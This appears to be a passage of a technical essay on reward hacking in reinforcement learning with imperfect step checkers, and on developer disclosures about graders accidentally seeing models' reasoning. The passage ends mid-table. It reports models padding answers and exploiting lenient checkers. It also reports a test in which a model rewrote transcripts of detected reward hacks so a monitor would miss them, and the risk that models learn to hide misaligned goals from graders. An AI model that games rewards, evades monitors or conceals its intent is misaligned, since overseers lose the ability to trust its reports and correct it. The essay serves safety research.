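If the log identifies the skipped steps, the developer can later restore full coverage by running the checker on only those steps, which are 10 per cent of the total. If the log contains only scores, the developer has to recheck every step with a 1, which is 73 per cent of all steps. Either way, the new verdicts improve the evidence about those steps but don't undo the training, since the policy has already learned from the original credit.

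## What happens to a model trained on unreliable step checks?

Formulas can predict how a checker's errors affect training, but the predictions are hard to test. When a reward rises, researchers usually can't tell whether the model improved or learned to exploit the checker's errors, because they have no perfect checker to compare against. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using an access-control task in which software can compute the true score of every explanation.

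### An experiment with a known true score

The model explains the decisions of a system that follows a list of rules. Ten features describe each request, including the tool it would use, the user's role and any earlier violations. Each feature has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, and software can compute the decision for all of them. To find the reasons for a decision, the software fixes some features, varies all the others, and checks whether the decision ever changes. If it never does, the fixed features are sufficient for the decision. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any one of them is removed.

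The true score of an explanation combines its precision $P$, the share of the cited features that belong to a minimal sufficient reason, with its recall $R$, the share of the best-matching reason that it cites:

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The software then subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation gets a score of 1 if it cites only those three features. If it also cites five irrelevant ones, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.55.

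The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean faithfulness to the system's rules, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation reflects how the language model produced it. Each explanation also gets a single score, so applying the results to rewards for separate steps is an inference.

The researchers built seven kinds of imperfect checker, each with one fault. One checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency checker tests whether the cited features settle the decision, so it ignores irrelevant extras. The recall checker ignores extras too. Of the next three, one misreads features at random, one confuses similar features, and one uses a list of rules with one rule missing. The last is a language-model judge that determines which features an explanation cites.

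Before training, the researchers ran most of the checkers on prepared explanations and measured their selection error. They also recorded whether each checker was *optimistic*, scoring explanations too high on average, or *pessimistic*, scoring them too low. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps against each checker. The exact program also scored every rollout, but its scores affected training only in the control runs. The model's true score at the start was 0.731.

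| Checker used for training | Selection error | True score afterwards | Checker's own score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program (control) | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 |
| One rule missing | 2.3–4.2% | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.619, 0.458 |
| Confuses similar features | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.961, 0.975 |
| Language-model judge | 9.0% | 0.865 | 1.000 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 4.3% | 0.821 | 0.814 |
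| Misreads 15% of features | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 30.8% | 0.641 | 0.456 |
| Decision only | 50.4% | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Recall | 13.2% | 0.692 | 1.000 |
| Sufficiency | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 |

Where two values appear, they come from two separate runs. The true scores come from 96 requests under rules that the model never saw in training, and the last column comes from measurements during training. The selection error for a missing rule depends on which rule is missing, and the researchers measured the judge's selection error on a different set of requests.

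Training had four kinds of outcome. The first was *padding*, which occurred with the two checkers that ignored irrelevant features. On the 96 held-out requests, the sufficiency checker gave the trained model an average score of 0.940, although its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model cited more features after training, an average of 7.5 instead of 6.0 (8.6 instead of 5.1 in a second run). Its explanations became slightly shorter, so a limit on length wouldn't have caught the problem.

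When the checker looked only at the decision, every rollout soon stated the right one and got the same reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no update. The researchers call this *starvation*. Random misreadings instead weakened the signal, and more misreadings did more damage. The result also depended on the training software. Training with 15 per cent misreadings brought the true score down to 0.083 in an earlier version that didn't limit the size of each update.

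Checkers that ranked explanations almost correctly did little or no harm, even if their scores were far off. For example, the language-model judge gave the model 0.884 instead of 0.731 at the start of training, yet the model ended up level with the controls. The judge's low selection error had predicted a good result, although the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit the inflated scores.

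The last column would be a poor guide to which runs went well. Four checkers gave final scores of 1.000 to models whose true scores ranged from 0.667 to 0.865. The checker with a missing rule gave only 0.619 and 0.458 to models that had improved about as much as the controls.

### What held up in the replication

The researchers repeated the experiment with different training software in eight more configurations, some of which used a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. All four outcomes appeared again. Training against the sufficiency checker lowered the true score relative to the control in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them.

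The size of the loss did not replicate. It was 0.218 in the original experiment but only between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new runs. The researchers tested several explanations, including the numerical precision of the model and the number of parameters that training could change, and none accounted for the difference. They had also fitted a formula to the original runs:

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

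Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that produced an update. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, but in the new runs it was 0.565 and 0.175. Optimistic checkers again did more damage for the same selection error, but a developer couldn't use the formula to predict how much.

Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 when it began reward training with a score of 0.672, but 0.087 when better initial training had raised that starting score to 0.764. A model may need some skill before it can exploit a checker. If so, experiments on small models could understate the problem, but the researchers trained no model with more than 4 billion parameters and measured damage on only one family of tasks. Several entries in the table also come from a single run.

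Even an exact score can fail to show the damage when the task changes. The researchers tested the trained models on five real access-control policies that were not used in training. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature, but it got the highest combined score of all the models, 0.779, because citing indiscriminately lowered its precision only a little on those policies and raised its recall a lot.

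### Training on scores from a process reward model

Developers are more likely to check steps with a PRM than with an exact program. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using PRM scores as the only reward. With a PRM called Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4 per cent.

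To find out what the PRM had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 afterwards, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43 per cent of the gain. They attribute the rest of the gain to content. Accuracy was close to zero, so most of that content can't have been correct reasoning, and they describe it as elaborate but flawed.

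Training against another PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, failed faster. The reward for a solution was its lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This resembles the judges that approve empty answers, except that the PRM wasn't clearly mistaken, since it had learned to find wrong steps and the sentence contains none. A log could therefore show that every step was checked and received a defensible score, even though the model solved none of the problems.

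Tests on a fixed set of solutions would have given little warning that ordinary training would completely defeat the Qwen PRM. Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The Skywork model's average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954, but the Qwen PRM's fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. *VeriGate* also reports results on an easier set of school maths problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on final answers solved 71.1 per cent of them, while one trained only on whole-solution scores from the Qwen PRM solved 31.2 per cent. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 92.3 and 92.0 per cent. The larger model's results were therefore almost unaffected, whereas in the Phi-3.5-mini experiment the more capable version did worse.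 The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether stronger models are more at risk.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why PRMs give too much credit. In PRM800K, 73.1 per cent of the steps are correct, but only 14.2 per cent of the solutions are correct throughout. A PRM that learns from such labels one step at a time tends to predict "correct". On *PRMBENCH*, the Qwen PRM accepted 95.4 per cent of correct steps, but also 69.3 per cent of wrong ones.

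If 30 per cent of the solutions are correct and $f$ is 10 per cent, the limit is 81 per cent, however many solutions the developer samples. A checker that never accepts a wrong solution has no such limit, even if it rejects most correct ones, because with enough samples a correct one will pass.

This theorem is about selecting from a fixed model, so it doesn't show that false positives cap what a model can learn. The theory in the previous section predicts no such cap when errors are random and there is no KL penalty. Experiments with random errors disagree about whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Gupta and Joshi report that in the coding experiments of Rad and colleagues, two checkers with the same Youden's index led to final scores of 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did. The score without errors was 20.8. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get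 Hacked* cites a study on school mathematics that found false negatives more damaging. One possible reason is that false positives do less harm when the model already gets most answers right, as the calculation of $J/\sigma$ suggested.

The stronger argument against false positives in training is that a policy can learn to trigger them, whereas it tends to learn to avoid false negatives. To reduce false positives, Agrawal and colleagues designed PRISM, a training method for PRMs. Given two possible next steps after the same opening, the PRM learns to score the right one higher. Some of the wrong steps come from later in the same solution, so they may be true but appear too early. On *PRMBENCH*, PRISM cut the false-positive rate from 69.3 to 47.1 per cent, while the false-negative rate rose from 4.3 to 12.7 per cent.

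A small model trained with the improved PRM solved 42.5 per cent of the school problems instead of 31.2. That is a clear gain, but the score is still far below the 71.1 per cent that *VeriGate* reports for training on final answers. The model also did slightly worse than before on two of the six test sets. The results for the original PRM are identical in the two papers, which share a lead author, so they probably come from one run and aren't independent evidence.

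### Errors that accumulate during training

A checker can become less reliable during training even if nobody changes it, because the policy's outputs change. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this for answers to medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language-model judge decides which criteria an answer meets. Scoring these criteria poses a similar problem to scoring steps, since each criterion earns separate credit.

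They trained one set of models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training rounds, they had a panel of three frontier models check whether the policy's answers met the criteria for which it had just begun to receive credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

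An audit before training would have made the weak judge's errors look less serious. On the untrained model's medical answers, the judge wrongly gave credit on only 10.3 per cent of all criteria. This figure and the later one have different denominators, but the later one describes what the policy was learning when it was measured.

The weak judge's rewards kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so the reward curve gave no reason to stop. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same increase in wrong credits.

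As training went on, the judges made more mistakes, but mostly of the same kinds. For example, a judge might accept an answer that only names a warning sign or only says when to see a doctor, although the criterion requires both. Gupta and Joshi describe a larger shift in another setting, where a checker without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one.

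Even with the stronger judge, frontier models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those that judged without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubric rewarded answers for including required content and didn't adequately cover these other qualities, so a judge could apply it correctly and still reward worse answers.

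### Evidence that imperfect checks can be good enough

In other experiments, models learned well from imperfect checkers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, again using rubrics. They selected 12 judges from 52 candidates and had three expensive frontier models score the trained models. Gemma 4 26B, which anyone can download, came within 1 point out of 100 of the best judge on average. It achieved 95 per cent of the available improvement, and its grading cost 98.8 per cent less than the frontier models' grading. An even cheaper judge achieved 82 per cent on average, but only 46 per cent on one set of medical tasks.

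Agreement with the frontier models helped spot very weak judges, but it didn't reliably identify the best ones. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score of 0.76 and produced one of the strongest policies. Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score when it judged the training of another copy of itself, yet that policy ended up worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues don't explain this failure. A copy may share the policy's blind spots, which an average agreement score wouldn't reveal.

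These results fit with those of Mahmoud and colleagues better than the titles suggest. A cheap judge in 2026 need not be weak, and Plesner and colleagues also found that weak judges can do harm. They measured the quality of the final policies, not the accuracy of individual credits, so a judge can do well in their study and still leave many false entries in a log. Language models judged both the checkers and the trained policies, so the findings also depend on those models not sharing a bias.

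Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested a naturally occurring weakness in programming rewards. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project added about 105 tests per task, which catch many mistakes that the original tests miss. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks with one set of tests or the other, running each version five times for 400 steps.

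The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the two groups of models were only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks. Zhang could rule out a disadvantage of more than 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence, which is within the acceptable limit of 1.5 points set before the experiment. Both groups had improved, so the small gap doesn't mean that training failed in both.

Some of the extra reward went to bad code. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the later ones. About 48 per cent were actually wrong (uncertainty range 36 to 61 per cent). Many of the others failed because the later tests were faulty.

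The model apparently didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. Wrongly rewarded programs were about as common at the start of training as at the end, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. For the task with the most persistent problem, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Zhang concludes that the tests failed to catch existing errors but didn't cause new ones. Two other small models gave similar results, but longer training or larger models might give different ones.

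### Which errors can the policy learn to use?

Gupta and Joshi compared 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reversed rewards on 40 per cent of the questions scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent when all rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30 per cent of the rewards were wrong.

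Errors that the policy can trigger are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi report the results of Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately built faults into a checker for arithmetic tasks. With an accurate checker, the policy solved 85.6 per cent of the problems. When the checker accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. When a trigger worked only half the time, however, the policy did not exploit it.

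Other errors, such as those from the weak MBPP tests, depend on the task rather than on anything the policy can easily add to its answer. A wrong program that passes one exercise's tests usually doesn't help with the next exercise, and there is no common phrase or format for the policy to learn. Gupta and Joshi found that such errors either reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, which fits Zhang's result.

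By contrast, a model that explains access-control decisions can pad any explanation with irrelevant features, and the sufficiency checker will still accept it. The same is true of the wording that the Skywork PRM favoured and of the empty opening sentence. To predict the effect of a faulty checker, a developer should therefore ask whether one behaviour works across many tasks.

This explanation is plausible, but researchers mostly applied it after seeing the results. Natural checkers also combine several kinds of error, and a stronger model may find a general trigger for an error that seems specific to one task.

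### Partial remedies

One remedy is to use the PRM only where final answers provide no information. *VeriGate* uses ordinary GRPO advantages for a group that contains both right and wrong final answers. It uses the PRM's step scores only when every rollout fails, because GRPO then has nothing to compare. The table compares results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model as percentages of problems solved.

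| Reward | School problems | MATH-500 | AMC competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| PRM score for the whole solution | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| The same score, used only when all rollouts fail | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| PRM step scores | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| Step scores, used only when all rollouts fail | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Restricting the PRM prevented nearly all the damage, and on the competition problems the combination did better than final answers alone. But the PRM still determines what the policy learns from the hardest problems. In the datasets that the researchers examined, every rollout failed on about 40 to 80 per cent of the problems, and PRM scores matched correctness least well on the harder ones. When some rollouts succeed, the PRM doesn't run, and every step gets credit from the final answer. A reader of the log would therefore have to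 know whether each score came from the PRM or the final answer.

*VeriGate* also proves that its method gives limited protection against exploitation. Like the process version of GRPO, the method adds all later scores to a step's own, but it normalises the sums instead of the individual scores. If the policy finds a trick that raises all the sums by the same amount, or multiplies them by the same factor, the advantages stay the same.

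Most tricks won't be so uniform. Suppose two rollouts fail, one with four steps and the other with eight, and a lenient PRM gives every step 0.9. From the first step to the end, the short rollout's scores sum to 3.6 and the long one's to 7.2, which gives their first steps advantages of +0.08 and +1.90. The advantage averages −0.61 over the short rollout's steps and +0.30 over the long one's, so the update favours the longer failure.

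Another remedy, *potential-based reward shaping*, prevents such gains by paying for changes in a score. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the checker's score for the work up to situation $s$, and set it to 0 when the rollout ends. Each step earns the change in $\Phi$ that it causes, and the last step also earns the outcome reward $R$. Over a rollout of $H$ steps, nearly everything cancels:

$$R + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)\big] = R - \Phi(s_1)$$

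The starting score $\Phi(s_1)$ depends only on the task, so it is the same for every rollout of that task. The totals therefore rank those rollouts exactly as the outcome reward does, however bad the checker is. Jia and colleagues similarly found that a policy can safely learn from changes in expected success.

Suppose the starting score is 0.5. The checker scores a wrong solution 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after the first three steps. These steps earn +0.2, +0.2 and +0.1, but the last step earns −1.0, so the total is −0.5. A correct solution gets lower scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. Its steps earn +0.1, 0, +0.1 and +0.3, so the total is +0.5. Getting higher scores from the checker along the way therefore doesn't increase the policy's total reward.

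But the first three steps of the wrong solution still have more credit in the log than those of the correct one. The method leaves the best policy for the outcome reward unchanged, but it doesn't check whether the steps are right. Leaving that policy unchanged also depends on the implementation. Subtracting an average from every step score, as the process version of GRPO does, changes the totals of long and short rollouts by different amounts, so the terms no longer cancel in the same way.

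### A useful reward can still be poor evidence

GRPO needs a reward that ranks the rollouts in a group well enough, most of the time. Someone who cites the reward as evidence needs its value to mean something outside the group, and sometimes needs it to be right about a particular step. The access-control checker with a missing rule ranked rollouts well enough for training, but its scores would have led a reader to think two successful runs had gone badly. The weak MBPP tests erred in the other direction. They were good enough to train on at that scale, but a report that quoted the training reward would have overstated the model's performance by several points.

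Individual reward records can still be wrong when a model does well on held-out tasks. Each of the wrong programs that Zhang found had passed its tests and earned a reward. Those rewards may not have made the final model worse, but an auditor who relied on one of those passes would accept faulty code.

A rising process reward is even harder to interpret, because the policy may have learned to write better steps or to write steps that the checker overrates. *VeriGate* shows how a second checker can help distinguish these cases. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained only on the Qwen PRM's scores received an average of 0.508 from that PRM and 0.033 from Math-Shepherd, which was not used in its training. The policy trained with restricted use of the Qwen PRM received 0.201 from that PRM and 0.142 from Math-Shepherd. Both policies answered fewer than 2 per cent of the problems correctly,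 so the first policy's much higher reward did not come with better answers.

The comparison exposed the inflated score, but it can't show that the other policy reasoned well, because Math-Shepherd is itself unreliable at scoring individual steps. Rewording solutions, as Tiwari and colleagues did, also needs no answer key and can reveal a preference for style. To show that the steps improved, a developer would need reliable judgements of steps from early and late in training, made by a checker the policy couldn't have learned from.

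## What have developers' own disclosures shown about reward records?

Grading a model's private reasoning may teach the model to hide bad intent, so Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep that reasoning away from the graders that set rewards. In 2026, both companies disclosed that they had accidentally exposed it to graders. These incidents show how hard it can be to establish afterwards what a grader was shown.

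OpenAI's graders had access to too much information, whereas the check in the notebook problem timed out. The graders ran and returned scores, so execution coverage could have been 100 per cent. They also scored whole rollouts, not single steps. But in both cases a safety claim depended on what a grader had read, which a list of scores can't show.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used internally and released to a few customers, might take harmful actions on its own. According to the update, Anthropic does not train against monitoring that reads a model's chain of thought, with two exceptions. Filters with access to the reasoning screened some transcripts of earlier models before Anthropic trained on them, and a technical error gave the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 per cent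 of reinforcement learning episodes.

The error affected tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. How much it mattered depends on what the reward code did with the extra text. A program that compares a finished spreadsheet with the expected one would have ignored it. A preference model, trained to predict which responses people would prefer, could have given a lower score for a stated plan to cut corners. Anthropic says that preference models received the reasoning "in some cases", so the 8 per cent measures how much was exposed to the error, and the effect could be much smaller.

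Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. The SHADE-Arena test gives a model a secret side task alongside its main one. In transcripts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected about 3.8 per cent of the time, up from about 0 per cent for earlier models. This increase can't be attributed to the error, because Mythos Preview is also far more capable than its predecessors. The same error also affected two of those predecessors, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so comparing Mythos Preview with them doesn't isolate the error's effect.

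The error would have weakened a safety argument more if that argument had relied on the reasoning being complete. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model fully reports how it reasons. It claims only that Mythos Preview does not seem able to reliably disguise the step-by-step work it does in its written reasoning. In one test, researchers replaced the reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model solved math problems just as well, which suggests that it had not hidden useful information in the exact wording.

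*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two earlier incidents. In one, a separate technical error exposed reasoning from Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Error-detection software could not have caught the Opus 4 case, because nobody had clearly defined it as an error.

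### How an audit could have found the errors

Redwood Research argues that someone who read 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, 100 random episodes have about a 99.98 per cent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one affected episode, and 36 are enough for a 95 per cent chance. The smaller error affected at most 0.01 per cent of samples, so 100 examples would have had at most about a 1 per cent chance of including it. An auditor would have needed about 30,000 examples for a 95 per cent chance, or would have had to concentrate on the end of training.

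The audit works only if the inputs still exist and the auditor knows that reasoning shouldn't be in them.

Redwood Research also proposes a test that needs no human reader. The developer takes a stored rollout, changes only the reasoning, runs the grader again and compares the two scores. If they differ by more than the grader's usual variation, the reasoning influenced the reward. The test can run on a large scale, but it detects whether the reasoning affected the score, not whether the grader had access to it. A grader that reads the reasoning but reacts only to a rare kind of sentence would pass unless the altered text happened to contain one.

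Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours, and that building a reasonably reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It admits that it is speculating without inside knowledge of the company. It guesses that many teams built training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them, which would be an ordinary reason for such a mistake to persist through several models.

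### Undeserved rewards that a monitor missed

Anthropic also disclosed that it looks for *reward hacks*, ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended, by examining environments before training and monitoring episodes during training. It has not measured how well examining the environments works, and knows that this check missed some faulty ones.

Anthropic tested the monitor by running a key part of it on a set of realistic reward hacks. It flagged about 90 per cent of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It did not reliably flag a hack in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it. This kind of false positive matters most to someone reading a reward log, because the grader ran, read the right text and recorded a pass. The monitor also had trouble with hacks in which a model completes only the part of a task that will be graded.

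Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of detected hacks so that the monitor would miss them. In a single attempt, the model never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded with about 40 per cent of the hacks. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train models against this monitor. That reply is fair as long as Anthropic does not train against the monitor, but the 8 per cent error shows that a company can be wrong about what its training includes.

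### OpenAI's incident

Redwood Research's essay on Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning out of training. It cited OpenAI's model o3, which often wrote openly about intending to misbehave. OpenAI later found that it had made a mistake similar to Anthropic's. The published figures concern GPT-5.4, so the praise may have been right about o3, but an informed outsider could not tell from one model's behaviour what graders would read when its successors were trained.

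OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research before publication. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that the graders were language models that read transcripts and gave scores, which helped determine the reward. In some of the training of recent OpenAI models, those transcripts included the models' reasoning. OpenAI discovered this by running a new automated detection system on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of rollouts. At that rate, an audit of 100 random inputs would have had a 78 per cent chance of including at least one affected case.

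OpenAI then had to work out whether the mistake had damaged *monitorability*, the degree to which people or programs can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. It offered two main lines of evidence that the mistake had not done so.

For the first, OpenAI compared the scores of graders that saw the reasoning with those of graders that did not. The two kinds disagreed roughly as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions, so access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards. For the second, OpenAI tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training and found it fairly constant. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

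The reviewer called this moderately strong evidence because it rules out a huge effect from exposure. It can't rule out a small effect on the graders that still matters for the model. Two graders with different instructions might easily disagree 3 per cent of the time, so nobody would notice if access to the reasoning changed 1 per cent of the scores.

The reviewer describes a hypothetical case in which the model's reasoning mentions wanting power in 0.1 per cent of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those rollouts. During training, the model learns not to mention this goal, but the rest of its reasoning stays the same. The monitorability score therefore does not change, and the comparison of graders is too coarse to detect the change in reasoning.

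In a million rollouts, the affected grader would score 15,000, and 15 of those would contain the admission. (The review gives the overall share as 1.5 in 10,000, which would be right if 1 per cent of the affected rollouts contained the admission. At 0.1 per cent, the share is 1.5 in 100,000.) Even this small share could amount to a lot of training, because the reviewer guesses that the full run could have involved ten trillion tokens. The smaller share would then come to 150 million tokens, and the larger to 1.5 billion. The reviewer thinks the larger share might exceed the amount of training in almost any published study of how quickly graded reasoning becomes unreliable.

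OpenAI also tested this question by deliberately grading reasoning in various ways. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than in any of the released models, yet several properties of the reasoning hardly changed. The reviewer found this compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might learn to suppress a rare admission much faster or more slowly than it learns to sound confident, and the experiments did not cover that.

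Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the news had raised about deploying these models. The reviewer put the chance that the mistake had taught the models to hide signs of misaligned goals at perhaps 3 per cent. If it had, a monitor would probably still detect a model setting out to do something harmful, because the model would plan the action in its reasoning. But evidence about the model's motives, useful for understanding this model and later ones, would be lost.

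Grading is only one way for reasoning to become less informative. A model trained on earlier models' transcripts can inherit their habits, and rewards for the final answer can change how it writes its reasoning. The reviewer thinks either could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Anthropic mentions that its own models learned partly from transcripts that trace back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A full record of grader inputs would show whether graders received the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning is reliable.

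### Three ways to treat missing information

The first draft of OpenAI's post left out facts that the reviewer needed. OpenAI added answers to the most important questions, but it did not publish the scale of its training, which is commercially sensitive. Its staff also told the reviewer that the hypothetical case was unlikely but that they could not say why. Redwood Research describes three ways to handle such gaps.

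A reader can *assume the best* and suppose that the missing facts would support the developer's conclusion. On this view, OpenAI's post looks very reasonable, and the staff's assurance counts as evidence because they have presumably looked at the transcripts.

A reader can also *ignore undefended evidence* and draw conclusions only from what the developer has published, in which case the assurance counts neither for nor against. The reviewer's approach was closest to this one. It makes the post look somewhat weaker, because in several places OpenAI says that something is fine based on evidence it doesn't share.

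A reader who *assumes the worst* asks whether the post would still be convincing if OpenAI had selected its evidence to persuade. The reviewer found it "absolutely not convincing" by this standard. Such a reader would want to know whether OpenAI had tried other measures of monitorability and left out the ones that fell. The reviewer does not accuse OpenAI of doing this. Applying the standard shows how much a conclusion depends on trust.

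Suppose a developer's reward log credits 1,000 steps, and the developer publishes passing verdicts for 750 of them and no information about the rest. A trusting reader treats all 1,000 as checked. A reader who counts only the steps with published verdicts treats 750 as checked and makes no claim about the other 250. A suspicious reader assumes the 250 were withheld because they look bad, and wants proof that the 750 verdicts are genuine. The second approach seems right for most purposes, but a decision about a dangerous model may call for the suspicious one, and then the developer has to give someone outside the company access to the records.

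Developers can give some access of this kind without publishing everything. Anthropic removed sensitive passages from its public risk update, but planned to show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the removals were appropriate. OpenAI let Redwood Research criticise a draft of its post, and the post was better as a result.

The disclosures should count in the developers' favour. A company that never looks for such errors has none to report, so judging developers by how few errors they admit would favour the least careful. Redwood Research thanked both companies for their openness but argued that the mistakes showed a lack of care that would be dangerous with more capable models. Anthropic similarly said its own errors reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for such models.

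### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI later proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

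The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning, several of which are relevant to reward records. Under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, both people and AI agents should review training datasets, and developers should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. The guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model.

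The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that implementing the full list of precautions would put the field far ahead of where it is now, but doubted that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This worry seems fair for any such list, because a safety case has to argue that the precautions are enough, and each one has to have worked. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had meant to keep reasoning away from graders, at least for their recent models, but a safety case that said they had done so would have been wrong.

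OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had begun to use safety cases and was evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Anthropic has announced plans to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and to describe the process in its risk reports. The review is meant to find conflicts that Claude can detect, so its results will depend on what Claude is shown. If the sample includes the rewards but not the graders' inputs, the review could miss another error like the one that affected 8 per cent of episodes.

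Unalterable transcripts also don't show what each grader read. They preserve what the model wrote, including its reasoning, but a grader that saw the reasoning and one that didn't could give the same transcript identical scores. After training the models, OpenAI had to reconstruct which graders had read what. To have a direct record, a developer would have to store the text each grader received along with the score it gave.

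## What must a reward record contain, and who can vouch for it?

If it had stored a copy of what each grader received, OpenAI would not have needed its reconstruction. But such a copy wouldn't reveal the timeout at step 3 of the notebook problem, because that checker received the right text and then ran out of time. A record needs more fields to show both failures. The design below borrows from several systems built for related purposes, none specifically for step rewards, and adds fields for the ways a step can earn credit without a valid check.

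### Eight fields

Several of the fields use a *hash*, a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same text.

| Field | What it holds | A failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Step and context | Rollout and step number, with hashes of the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself | A pass for "144 ÷ 9 = 16" reused for "144 ÷ 9 = 18" |
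| Checker | Version, instructions, settings and time limit | A tolerance or prompt that changed halfway through training |
| Input received | The exact text that reached the checker, or its hash | A truncated step, or private reasoning that the grader should not have seen |
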